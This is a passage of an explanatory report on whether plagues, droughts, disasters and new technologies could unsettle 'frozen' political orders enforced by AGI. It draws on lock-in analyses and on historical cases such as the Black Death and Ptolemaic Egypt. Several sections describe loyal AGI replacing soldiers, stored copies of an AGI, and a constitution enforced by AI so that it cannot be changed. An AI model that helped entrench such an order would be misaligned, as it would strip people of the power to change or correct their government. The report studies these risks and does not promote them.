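# Environmental and technological shocks as pressures on frozen institutions

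## What a frozen order is and what counts as a shock

Institutions often change because an event alters the conditions their rules were suited to, and the rules stop working. An epidemic may kill a large share of a country's workers, a river valley may dry out, or a new machine may make an old trade worthless. Historians and social scientists have long studied such events. More recently, a few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether anyone could build a political order that no such event would ever change.

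A *frozen order* is a set of governing institutions whose designers intend its rules, rulers or goals not to change. Many past rulers would have liked one, but none had the means to keep it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could supply the means, by making it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The paper says much less about whether anyone will build them. A *shock* is an event or trend that changes the conditions under which an institution works and that the people running it did not choose.

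### Institutions, and the machines that might run them

In ordinary speech, the word *institution* covers many things, from the family to the post office. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist North (1993) used it for the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. These include formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms of behaviour, and the enforcement of both. He compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, such as parties, firms and churches, to its players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, by contrast, deals mainly with institutions that are also organisations, meaning structures of roles with attached tasks and rules. These structures usually outlive the people who fill the roles.

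In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules that governs how a society acts, together with the people or machines that enforce them. A tax system with its inspectors and courts is one example. Governments matter most to the question of freezing because they organise the other institutions.

The words "or machines" depart from the usual account. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry assumes that human beings fill the roles, and notes that an institution's nature partly reflects their character, as the British government during the Second World War partly reflected Churchill's. People also grow old, want things for themselves and sometimes disobey, so anyone who wants to keep an order unchanged has a reason to prefer machines.

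These writers have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), here meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues assume only roughly human ability, since they think their argument does not need superhuman AI. They do not claim that a stable order would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take longer to develop.

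Governments in late 2026 mostly use AI for clerical work. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes a public platform in Abu Dhabi that renews certain licences without being asked. *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, from UA.News, reports that Japanese officials can have an AI agent write up and circulate the minutes of their meetings. A World Economic Forum framework, described in the trade publication PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, rates half of 70 government functions as ready for such agents, with appointments, document checks and public information rated highest. These tasks are far from making law, commanding an army or deciding what a government is for.

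### Rules, rulers and goals

A frozen order can fix the rules, who holds power, or the goals, and it can fix one without the others. A deed on a private estate fixes a rule when it prescribes the colour of every front door, regardless of who owns the houses or what they prefer. A family restaurant that can pass only from parent to child fixes who holds power, though each new owner may rewrite the menu. A scholarship fund fixes a goal when its money must always send children from one village to university, though its trustees and investments may change.

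AGI might allow someone to freeze any of these for a whole country. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how rules could be frozen. A dominant power would write a constitution and build an AGI that understands it and aims to enforce it. Police and military machines would obey the constitution and consult that AGI when its meaning was disputed. The authorities would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident could destroy them all. They would also reload the original version to check whether the AI systems doing the work still followed the text after what they had learned since. For frozen rulers, he imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Frozen values concern him most, because he thinks their persistence matters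 much more than the survival of a particular person or regime.

The effect of a shock depends on whether an order's rules, goal or rulers are frozen. Suppose that a river shrinks. An order with frozen rules for sharing the water is in trouble because those rules must change. An order with a frozen goal, such as the supremacy of one religion, can redraw every water right in the country and remain as frozen as before. Frozen rulers can also change their policy as they please, but the order ends if the shortage turns the army against them.

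Institutions can also be partly frozen. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. Founders need not achieve full stability at once, either. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a young order only has to survive the shocks that come before its next round of reinforcement.

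*Lock-in* means a point after which some important feature of society has far fewer likely long-run outcomes than before, though some writers define it instead by whether anyone could still make a change. Lock-in is a result rather than a plan, which distinguishes it from a frozen order. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was a plan for a frozen order, but it fell after twelve years without locking in the future its founders wanted. Human extinction would count as lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues, though it would leave no order at all.

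### Sorting shocks

An event can count as a shock whether or not it changes an institution. If only events that changed institutions counted, shocks would force change by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. A reform that a government plans is not a shock to that government, but a bank run is, even if the government's own banking laws made it likely, because nobody chose it.

Shocks differ in speed and in source. Gerschewski (2021), in *Explanations of Institutional Change*, argues that political scientists have tended to conflate the two. One body of research studies sudden shocks from outside, which open a *critical juncture*, a short period in which the usual constraints on institutions loosen and choices have lasting effects. More recent critics of that research have concentrated on gradual change from within. In Gerschewski's view, both groups have neglected the other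 two combinations, slow pressure from outside and sudden rupture from within.

It also matters whether people have faced a similar shock before. A city that has lived through three epidemics may have quarantine rules, a burial service and some idea of how long the trouble will last, none of which it had during the first. North warned that a society's accumulated experience will not necessarily equip it to solve new problems. In his account, societies that get "stuck" have beliefs and institutions that fail to confront such problems.

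Five examples show how the three lines work together.

| Shock | Speed | Source | Known or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | Fast | Outside | Known, after the first visit |
| Century of drying | Slow | Outside | Known, though perhaps longer than any on record |
| Depleted fishery | Slow, sometimes with a sudden end | The order's own fishing rules | Known |
| Printing press | Slow | Inventors within the society, without its rulers' planning | New |
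| Financial crash | Fast | The order's own rules on credit and banking | Known, often in an unfamiliar form |

Some of these placements are debatable. A drying climate is an external shock if the cause is natural, but an internal one if the order caused it by felling forests or through its own emissions. The printing press was a local invention in Mainz but an import almost everywhere else. The classification often depends on where one draws the border of the order, and the wider the border, the more of its own shocks an order produces. A world government would have no foreign enemies or foreign banks, so only nature could shock it from outside.

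Judging a shock by its speed can also mislead. Fish catches may decline for decades and then fail within a few seasons, and officials who watch only for sudden events will not notice the decline until it becomes a crisis.

### What unsettled past states

Why have governments not lasted? Finnveden and colleagues name four causes, and for each they explain why it might matter less in future.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious kind of shock. The Aztec empire had stood for about a century when the Spanish and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited in the paper, thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies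 abroad. A world government would not face these pressures because it would have no foreign neighbours.

Ageing and death are another source of change. Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when it was cited, indicates that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged. This is compatible with Caplan's claim, which concerns what successors do rather than how long rulers last. But it suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, so immortality alone would not extend their rule by much. AGI systems would not age, and with enough copies they would not be vulnerable to assassins.

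Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press contributed significantly to the spread of Protestantism. The authors expect such change to stop favouring new values once there is nothing major left to invent, and perhaps sooner if one coalition is already so strong that no new technology could help a rival overtake it.

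The remaining threat is internal rebellion. It can succeed because a state's own soldiers and police launch a coup or stand aside when they could stop one, or because rebels defeat forces that stay loyal. Replacing human soldiers with loyal AGI would rule out the first route, and a large enough gap in strength between regime and population would rule out the second.

The authors acknowledge that this list is incomplete and that its entries overlap. They use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability, because the causes of the instability could disappear. That is fair as far as it goes, but the entries are of different types. Technological change is a pressure on a government, whereas rebellion is often the way a pressure threatens it. A failed harvest, for example, might bring down a government by driving hungry soldiers to rebel. If AGI replaced those soldiers,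 the harvest could fail and the rulers could stay in power. This supports the authors' argument about who holds power, but it is little evidence of whether the rules would survive.

Finnveden and colleagues do not include natural disasters among the four. They treat them separately, as a possible threat to the institution's existence, and conclude that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive them. They say little about whether a lesser disaster might push a surviving order to govern differently. *Weak point in “most important century”* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives a similar list that does include natural events. It names changes in climate and dwindling resources, along with death, the turnover of generations and governments' limited ability to monitor what goes on, as things that stopped past rulers from keeping society unchanged. Karnofsky's list is more useful for droughts and fisheries.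 Neither list has a separate entry for financial crashes.

### Two rival claims

One view is that shocks will always force institutions to change, since civilisation has been in constant flux throughout history. The rival view is that sufficiently capable AI would stop shocks from forcing such change. MacAskill, who raises the first view in order to answer it, expects that with advanced technology "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed", and that upheavals from new inventions will end too. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in a slot. The comparison illustrates his claim but doesn't support it. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again, whereas the two views disagree about whether anything will keep pushing human societies to change.

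The record of past change is weaker evidence than it looks, since no earlier ruler had AGI. But nobody has yet seen an order run by AGI face a plague or a crash, either. Karnofsky, who defends the second view, says he is far from confident in his reasoning, and he doubts that technology would end competition between societies as easily as it would end the other causes of change.

The two sides may also mean different things by "change". A plague can force a government to rewrite its rules on trade and travel within a week without changing its goals. Anyone who claims that shocks always force change needs to specify what changes, because the claim is much easier to defend for rules than for goals.

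Learning can also change institutions. North thought it was the most fundamental long-run source of change, and that competition drives it while monopoly discourages it. A *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic power over its whole world, would face no competition. By North's reasoning, its managers would have less incentive to learn, which would help keep the order as it was but might also leave it badly prepared for the next shock.

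AGI systems could perhaps keep learning without a rival to spur them, but their goals might change as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that AI could store values and fend off attackers than that its goals would stay the same as it learned about the world, and they admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. This matters for unfamiliar shocks because the AI would have a lot to learn from them.

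## How a shock changes an institution: the Black Death and other pandemics

A plague can change an institution only by changing what people can do to one another or what they will put up with, and it can do this in several ways. The Black Death, the plague epidemic that reached Europe in 1347, did so in most of these ways at once, which is one reason economists and historians keep studying it.

### From a shock to a new rule

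The best-studied way that pandemics change institutions is through bargaining power. If an epidemic kills half the workers in a county but leaves the fields intact, each survivor becomes worth more to an employer. A labourer whose lord refuses better terms can look for another lord who will offer them. The first lord must then pay more or spend more on catching runaways. Once enough lords have paid more, the old rule about what labourers owe no longer applies in practice, even if nobody has repealed it.

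A shock can also drain a government's revenue by killing taxpayers. A ruler who cannot pay sheriffs and soldiers may lose the power to enforce rules he still wants. He can give up some of his powers in exchange for cooperation, or he can let the rules lapse.

Legitimacy depends on belief, so priests and kings who claim to protect their people lose authority when they plainly fail to. They then need money or force to get the obedience that used to be a habit. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022), a survey of the research, lists both a decline in the authority of religious institutions and the emergence of stronger states among the plague's long-run effects. So even if the plague reduced royal revenue at first, it did not permanently weaken European governments.

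A shock may also help opponents of a rule act together. Many people can dislike a rule and still obey it because each expects the others to obey. A disaster that everyone notices at the same time gives them a reason to expect others to join them in resisting, especially if they had been hiding their dislike.

Finally, pandemics kill office-holders. In June 1349 the English crown wrote to the bishops about clergy who were refusing to serve without what it considered excessive pay. The Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Ordinance of Laborers, 1349* shows that Canterbury's copy went to a caretaker because there was no archbishop. Thomas Bradwardine filled the vacancy that summer and died of plague within weeks. Offices usually survive such deaths, as this one did, but the deaths change an institution when the successors want something different or when the dead knew things that nobody had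 written down.

### Critical junctures and slow undermining

None of these routes has a fixed outcome. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period only has to be short compared with what follows, so a decade can count if the outcome lies a century ahead, but not if it lies one year ahead. The agents they have in mind are mostly powerful people such as ministers and judges.

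On this definition, a critical juncture need not end in change. Leaders may consider a new order, come close to adopting it, and then restore the old one. Capoccia's work on Europe between the world wars covers democracies that survived their crises as well as those that broke down, and a historian who studied only the breakdowns would get a distorted idea of what crises do. A juncture is also specific to one institution. The same upheaval may open a country's party system to change without affecting its type of regime.

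Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a slow cause crosses a threshold. A well-prepared ruler who wants to freeze an order might save it by choosing well at a critical juncture, but by the time a slow cause reaches its tipping point, most of the opportunities to choose have passed.

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain how an institution can itself produce such a slow cause. They begin from game theory, in which an institution lasts as long as each person does best by going along with it, given that others do. Whether this holds depends on background conditions such as wealth, skills and population size. People making a decision this year take those conditions as given, but the institution may alter them over decades. Greif and Laitin call these conditions *quasi-parameters*.

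Greif and Laitin use a state pension as an example. Pensioners with an income live longer, and workers who expect a pension have fewer children, so the scheme slowly raises the ratio of old to young. Each person's expected return falls, but political support for the scheme rises because a larger share of voters depends on it. Greif and Laitin therefore treat the pension as self-reinforcing, meaning that people would support it in a wider range of circumstances than before. An institution undermines itself when that range shrinks.

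An institution can be undermined for a long time without visible change, because people may not notice that conditions have shifted, may have no attention to spare for it, or may be unable to agree on a different rule. Meanwhile, the size of the shock needed to end the institution keeps falling. When a crisis comes, the change looks abrupt and people attribute it to the crisis. Greif and Laitin also conclude that an institution that does not reinforce itself at least weakly will eventually fail, even without an outside shock. This should worry the designer of a frozen order.

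### England tries to freeze wages

In October 1347 ships carrying merchants from the Crimea brought the plague to Messina in Sicily. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that it killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Some Economics of the Black Death*, 2022). The toll varied widely from place to place. Bremen lost at least half its people, while Nuremberg lost about a tenth.

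In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Gingerich and Vogler (2021) describe two problems that such losses created for a lord whose peasants had to work his land. First, his remaining peasants could earn far more elsewhere, so more of them would risk punishment and run away. Guarding them also cost more per head, because policing is cheaper per worker when the workforce is large. Second, neighbouring lords were also desperate for labour. Lords could hold wages down only by agreeing not to poach one another's labourers, and a lord whose crops were rotting in the field had a strong incentive to break the agreement. If the death toll was high enough, the agreement collapsed and something like free wage labour emerged by default. After a milder loss, lords could afford the guards, keep to the agreement and sometimes demand more work than before.

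The English crown tried to prevent this outcome by law. Its ordinance of 1349 ordered people to work for the wages customary in 1346–7 or a few years earlier. Less than two years later, Parliament heard that workers were ignoring the ordinance and asking for two or three times the old rate. It responded with *The Statute of Labourers, 1351* (translation in Dobson 1970), which set a master carpenter's daily wage at 3d and a mower's at 5d an acre. Labourers had to swear twice a year to obey, and in most counties they could not leave their village for summer work elsewhere if there was work at home. Every village had to build stocks for those who refused. A worker who broke the oath faced forty days in prison, then a quarter of a year for a second conviction.

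Parliament also required justices to sit at least four times a year and ask whether local constables had hidden offences in return for a bribe or as a favour to a friend. Fines and excess wages went towards the village's taxes, which gave taxpayers a reason to report their neighbours' offences.

The chronicler Henry Knighton thought the statute had failed. He wrote that servants worked worse from day to day after it, though the king's profits and power kept growing. Most contemporaries agreed that it had not held wages down. The historian Bertha Putnam, whose study Dobson cites, made a strong case that prosecutions in the 1350s were efficient and had some success. Court records from Lincolnshire fit both accounts, since they show labourers and employers still breaking the law, and still being caught, two decades later. In 1373 jurors accused three men of mowing at 8d an acre instead of 5d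 and of taking 3s 4d too much each, which implies about thirteen acres apiece. The next year they accused an employer of luring away another's servant with a mark a year and his food.

The statute could slow the rise in wages, but it could not replace the workers who had died, and in the long run the wage freeze failed. Western Europe had higher real wages for roughly 250 years, and lords there gave up many of the labour services that peasants had owed them. Knighton's remark about the king's profits suggests that the system built to enforce the old rule could make money even as the rule broke down.

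### Why serfdom faded in the west and hardened in the east

In eastern Europe, serfdom grew harsher in the centuries after the plague, even though labour was scarce. The economist Evsey Domar offered a reason in 1970. He argued that free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does not work cannot all exist together, because free peasants with their own land have no need to work for a lord. Where workers are scarce and land is plentiful, lords will want the state to bind peasants to the land. Domar recognised that this did not explain England, where serfdom declined even though labour was scarce. Whether lords got the state to restrict peasants depended on politics.

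The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villages had long experience of running their own affairs and resisting their lords together, whereas eastern villages had less. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the same contrast to argue more generally that a critical juncture can turn small differences in institutions into large ones. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky also used a formal model to show why labour scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. Scarcity raises the value of what a coerced worker produces, which makes coercion more tempting, but it also improves the worker's alternatives, which makes coercion harder.

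Gingerich and Vogler think the size of the shock determines which of these effects dominates. The plague killed a large share of people in much of western and south-western Germany, but relatively few in many towns further east. They think eastern lords kept their serfs partly because fewer serfs had died there.

In *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, Dittmar and Bosshart give politics a larger role. They find that eastern and western German cities had developed similarly before the plague, although power was more fragmented in the west. After it, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west.

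These explanations are hard to separate because the west had both the higher death toll and the more divided rulers. An ideal test would compare badly hit places under a single strong lord with badly hit places where several lords competed. The answer matters for a frozen order. If Brenner is right, a ruler who is well organised before a shock can use it to strengthen his control. If Gingerich and Vogler are right, some shocks were too large for even the best-organised medieval ruler to contain.

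### The plague in German elections

Gingerich and Vogler also asked whether the plague's effects could still show up in voting centuries later. They gave each place a score for its exposure to the Black Death:

score = Σ m × (1 − d)^k

Here m is the share of people killed in each recorded outbreak, d is the distance to that outbreak on a scale from 0 to 1, and k controls how quickly an outbreak's weight falls with distance. With k = 3, an outbreak that killed half a town adds about 0.36 to the score of a place at distance 0.1 and about 0.06 at distance 0.5. With k = 15, it adds about 0.10 at the nearer distance and almost nothing at the further one. The score includes outbreaks across a whole area because labourers could move, so a town could replace lost workers from neighbouring towns unless the whole region had been struck. Every test was run with five values of k, and most tests were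 run both with and without controls for things like rivers, ports and medieval trade.

| Outcome | Places compared | Difference for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in landholding (Gini, 0 to 1) | 397 electoral districts | Lower by 0.042 to 0.061 |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 382 electoral districts | Lower by 10.6 to 14.1 percentage points |
| Disputed elections, 1871–1912 | 397 electoral districts | About 16 to 27 per cent fewer |
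| Nazi vote, 1930 | 3,347 towns | Lower by 1.7 to 2.8 points |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 1,037 counties | Lower by 3.4 to 8.8 points |

The Conservatives of 1871 were the party of the landed nobility and opposed popular democracy, so the authors read a weak Conservative vote as a sign that people had stopped taking orders from their landlords. To show how this might have happened, they looked at 325 towns between 1300 and 1500. With one value of k and no controls, their estimates imply that a town with average exposure had about a 14 per cent chance of introducing local elections, compared with about 22 per cent for a town one standard deviation above average. These elections were usually open only to men with property. In Prussia around 1816, the badly hit areas had fewer large estates and fewer farm servants.

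The evidence is impressive, but it is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. The exposure score largely reflects how near a place lay to the centre of the pandemic, and it falls towards the north-east, so anything else that changed in that direction could produce the same pattern. The main results held in checks to test other explanations, which included adjusting for the share of Catholics and comparing places inside the same pre-plague borders. The evidence on town elections is weaker. Once controls were added, only 86 towns had enough data, and with the steepest discount for distance the result was no longer statistically significant.

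Without controls, exposure to the plague accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in landholding inequality but only 3 per cent of the variation between towns in the Nazi vote of 1930. The plague may have influenced that vote, but other factors explain most of it.

Gingerich and Vogler chose to study Germany partly because no central government there had been strong enough to wipe out local traditions before the nineteenth century. A dominant institution would be strong enough to do that. So even if a plague can shape politics for five hundred years, it may do so only where nobody has the power to undo its effects.

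### Do pandemics make societies more equal?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that large reductions in inequality have nearly always come from four kinds of violent shock: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemics. The Black Death is his strongest example of a pandemic reducing inequality. Wages rose as land lost value, and Gingerich and Vogler cite work by Guido Alfani and colleagues finding that wealth became less concentrated in the German lands, Piedmont and Tuscany.

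The Black Death's effects are harder to generalise. The rise in wages lasted only in parts of Europe, as Jedwab and colleagues point out, and eastern serfs gained little. Alfani's research has become a standard objection to the claim that pandemics reduce inequality. He found that inequality did not fall in a similar way after the plague of 1630, which was among the worst in Italian history. Part of his explanation is that rich families had changed how they passed on property. After the Black Death, heirs had often divided large estates among themselves. By 1630 many families had legal arrangements that kept an estate whole however many of its owners died. If he is right, the wealthy had learned from an earlier plague how to protect their estates in a later one, and those who run a frozen institution would hope to protect it from shocks in the same way.

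### COVID-19

Gingerich and Vogler, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, did not expect it to transform labour relations as the Black Death had. They argued that a disease can do so only if it kills on a very large scale, strikes people of working age, and does damage that societies cannot easily reverse. COVID-19 infected enormous numbers of people but killed a small fraction of them, mostly old people.

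Even so, employers in some countries struggled to find staff. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay in the United States rose fastest for low-paid workers after the pandemic, which narrowed the gap with the highly paid. Workers had gained slightly more bargaining power, which brought better wages under the existing rules but no institutional change comparable to the end of serfdom.

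Governments temporarily shut borders and schools, confined people to their homes and paid the wages of millions who were not working, measures few people would have expected in 2019. Most governments later gave up these powers. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, this looks more like a near miss than a new path, at least for how states are governed. Property and the basic structure of most governments changed little. Some smaller institutions did change. Many office workers never returned to the office five days a week, and in May 2025 World Health Organization members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, though they left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens to later negotiation.

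COVID-19 showed that modern states could absorb a disease with a low death rate. It is therefore weak evidence that they can absorb any pandemic, since one that killed a third of working adults would strain them far more.

### If AI did the labour and the enforcement

Such a disease would not have the same economic effect in a society run on AGI. AGI could do the work of the dead, so losing half the workforce would barely change the supply of labour. The survivors could not demand higher pay, because employers would not need their work. Gingerich and Vogler note that revolutionary technology, like a pandemic, can shift the price of labour. AGI would shift it in the opposite direction from a pandemic, by making labour abundant instead of scarce.

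This holds only if the automation is complete. If machines did nine-tenths of the work and depended on people for the rest, a plague among those people would give the survivors enormous leverage. Whoever controlled things the machines needed, such as electricity or chips, would also gain bargaining power. The closest equivalent to the Black Death would be a fault that disabled most of the machines. Human labour would suddenly be valuable again, if enough people still knew how to do the work.

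Enforcement would change just as much. The statute of 1351 relied on constables who favored friends and took bribes, and on lords who could gain by cheating. A loyal AI with access to every payment could catch a mower who took an illegal wage of 8d and an employer who poached workers on the same day. The AI would not get sick, and the government that ran it could fund itself from the output of machines instead of taxes on people. But a long power failure might cut off both the government's income and its police.

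People could still lose faith in such a government and find one another, but they would have fewer ways to act on their anger, since a strike does not threaten an employer who does not need the strikers. A catastrophe could still change the order by changing the minds of people whose consent counts. These might be a few hundred people who can instruct the AI, or voters, if the founders left some questions to a vote. Where humans still rule, a plague could also kill a ruler and leave an heir with other ideas.

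The slow process that Greif and Laitin describe does not depend on who does the labour. It could happen in an order where people hand all skilled work to machines because the machines do it better. Each year fewer people would be able to check or repair the machines, but nobody would have a reason to object in any single year. The order would look as stable as ever, even as a smaller fault became enough to bring it down. An AI could watch for such trends if its designers, or the AI itself, had thought to measure the right ones.

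## Natural disasters, unrest and changes of regime

An earthquake or a cyclone can leave many people hungry and angry at the same time, though it rarely kills enough of them to change wages across a continent, as the Black Death did. Historians have linked several changes of government to such disasters, but most governments survive them. Researchers have therefore asked whether a disaster makes a regime more likely to fall or change its form, and why some rulers emerge stronger.

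Much of the best evidence concerns dry years, because researchers who compare dry and wet years in the same country can be fairly confident that the government did not cause the difference in rainfall. They cannot be as confident that it did not cause a banking crisis.

### The window of opportunity

In 2001 Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed a theory of how a temporary hardship might produce a lasting change in who holds power. It starts from the fact that people give up income when they rebel, and they have less to give up in a bad year.

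Suppose joining an uprising would cost a farmer a fifth of her year's income, and the chance of a better government is worth 15 to her. In a normal year she earns 100, so rebelling would cost her 20 and she stays at home. In a drought year she earns 60, so rebelling would cost only 12 and she is willing to join. The ruler can keep her at home by giving her a little more than 3. But if his granary is empty, he can only promise to pay later, and she has no reason to believe him, because once the rain returns she will again have too much to lose and he will no longer need to keep his word. He must therefore offer something hard to take back, such as an elected parliament, or pay for repression.

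The theory applies to short shocks. If poverty made farmers willing to rebel every year, they could enforce the ruler's promises every year and would need a parliament less. The theory also works when everyone knows that the ruler did not cause the drought. The political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Samuel Huntington had earlier offered a different explanation, that recessions weaken autocrats because people take hard times as a sign of incompetence.

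In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) studied how rainfall relates to democracy in 41 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. They measured democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 to +10 and rates how a country chooses its leaders, how much political competition it allows and how tightly it constrains the executive. They compared each country with its own usual rainfall and trend, and removed the effects of anything that affected the whole region in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War.

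| Change linked to 10 per cent less rain | All countries | More agricultural half | Less agricultural half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, same year | −0.8% | −1.3% | −0.3% |
| Polity score, a year later | +0.15 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Chance of becoming a democracy, a year later | +1.3 points | +2.1 points | +0.8 points |

In an average year an autocracy in the sample had a 3.6 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, so an extra 1.3 percentage points is substantial. Madagascar, for example, moved to free elections after a severe drought in 1990. None of the estimates for the less agricultural countries is statistically distinguishable from zero. Brückner and Ciccone take this as support for their explanation, since rain should have little political effect where incomes depend little on it. However, these estimates all have the same sign as those for the farming countries, so the less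 agricultural countries may also experience a weaker effect.

Brückner and Ciccone also estimated that a 1 per cent loss of income caused by poor rain raises the chance of democracy by 1.3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that rain affects politics only through income, but they note that it might also do so in two other ways. Drought sends young men from villages to cities, where they can organise more easily, and heavy rain floods the roads that protesters need. The results also depend on satellite measurements of rain. In records based only on ground gauges, rainfall had no significant effect on income over the same years. Brückner and Ciccone attribute this to the loss of working gauges, which fell from an average of 40 per country in the 1960s to 8 after 2000.

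Barron, Miguel and Satyanath (2014) soon challenged the finding in *Economic Shocks and Democratization in Africa*. They reported that it did not hold under several reasonable checks, and they doubted that it offered any new insight into how countries become democratic.

Ciccone later returned to the question with a larger sample in *Rainfall, Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, written with Ismailov. The paper studied the most agricultural fifth of the world's countries, about thirty in all, with records that mostly began around 1960. It allowed for the fact that too much rain can ruin a harvest as well as too little. A typical year-on-year fall in rain raised the chance that an autocracy would be a democracy one year later by about 1.5 percentage points, and three to ten years later by 2 to 3 points. The democracies therefore tended to outlast the bad harvests that had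 helped to create them. The result held under several rival definitions of democracy, which makes it sturdier than the original, but it is not an independent replication. The typical fall in rain also reduced these countries' GDP by only about 0.4 per cent, a small loss to have such a large political effect.

Outside the most agricultural countries, Ciccone and Ismailov found no significant effect of rain on the harvest. They attribute this partly to irrigation. Farmers in the most agricultural countries typically irrigated about 0.7 per cent of farmland, compared with about 9 per cent in the next most agricultural group. If they are right, a government can remove much of the danger of a dry year with canals and pumps, long before it has advanced technology.

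### Riots as warnings

A ruler cannot see directly how many people are ready to rebel. In *The Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Aidt and Leon (2014) argue that he judges this partly from riots, which might grow into a revolution or give an opposition leader a crowd to direct. They combined rainfall records with news agency reports of more than 7,000 riots and similar disturbances in 41 African countries between 1990 and 2007. They counted a year as a drought if it was among the driest fifth for that country.

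Droughts increased rioting by nearly half. Aidt and Leon estimate that the riots caused by a drought raised the chance of a political transition beginning by 16.7 percentage points. The chance in an average year was 5.7 per cent. Of the 43 transitions they studied, 36 were towards democracy and 28 involved concessions by the government. The results were at least as strong for transitions with concessions alone, which suggests that rulers were giving way to pressure and not simply losing power in coups.

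The size of the estimate should be treated with caution because drought predicted riots only weakly by the usual statistical standard, and controlling for economic growth made the result less certain. The direct link between drought and the Polity score was in the expected direction but not significant. *Water scarcity and rioting* (2018) supports the link from drought to riots. It divides sub-Saharan Africa into small squares, follows them month by month, and finds that unusually dry conditions raised the likelihood of a riot by 8.3 per cent.

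Concessions can also achieve little. After months of strikes and street fighting in Togo in 1991, President Eyadéma legalised opposition parties and agreed to a national conference on democracy. When the conference tried to strip him of power, he prevented it by agreeing to a presidential election. The opposition boycotted the election because it expected fraud, and he won with 96 per cent of the vote.

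### Failed floods on the Nile

Ancient Egypt offers a much longer record of a state under repeated shocks. Its farmers depended on the Nile's summer flood, which came mainly from monsoon rain over the Ethiopian highlands. Large volcanic eruptions, even distant ones, can weaken that rain by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the upper atmosphere. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* (Manning, Ludlow and colleagues, 2017) dated past eruptions from traces in polar ice and compared them with Egyptian flood measurements made between 622 and 1902. The flood averaged 22 centimetres lower in eruption years.

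They then compared 16 eruptions with the starting dates of ten revolts under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt from 305 to 30 BCE. Revolts began more often in eruption years than chance would predict, and even more often two years later. Relief efforts may explain the delay. Cleopatra, for instance, released grain from state reserves when the Nile flood failed after eruptions in 46 and 44 BCE.

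In the best-documented episode, Ptolemy III had fought his way to Babylon in 245 BCE when a revolt at home forced him to turn back. A priestly decree of 238 BCE mentions that the Nile flood had failed in the preceding years and praises him for importing grain at great expense. Manning and colleagues think the cost of relief and the need to restore order helped end his war.

Ten revolts are very few for a statistical test, and looking for effects in many different years before and after the eruptions made it easier to find a pattern by luck. The dates of some ancient events are also uncertain. Even if the link between eruptions and revolts is real, the revolts did not bring a change of regime. One uprising around Thebes lasted twenty years, yet the dynasty ruled for 275 years in all, until it fell to Rome.

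The Ptolemies had to bargain with people whose support they needed. Egyptian priests issued more decrees praising the king in years with volcanic eruptions, which Manning and colleagues read as a sign that the crown was making deals with the priesthood to shore up its authority.

Eric Chaney's *Revolt on the Nile* (2013) uses centuries of flood records from medieval Egypt to show that the country's most powerful religious official was less likely to lose his post when the Nile flood was unusually high or low. Spending on religious buildings also rose relative to other construction. Chaney argues that hungry people might follow a religious leader into revolt, so the ruler could not risk offending him. The shock left both men in office but gave the religious leader more power over the ruler.

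### Disasters that strengthen rulers

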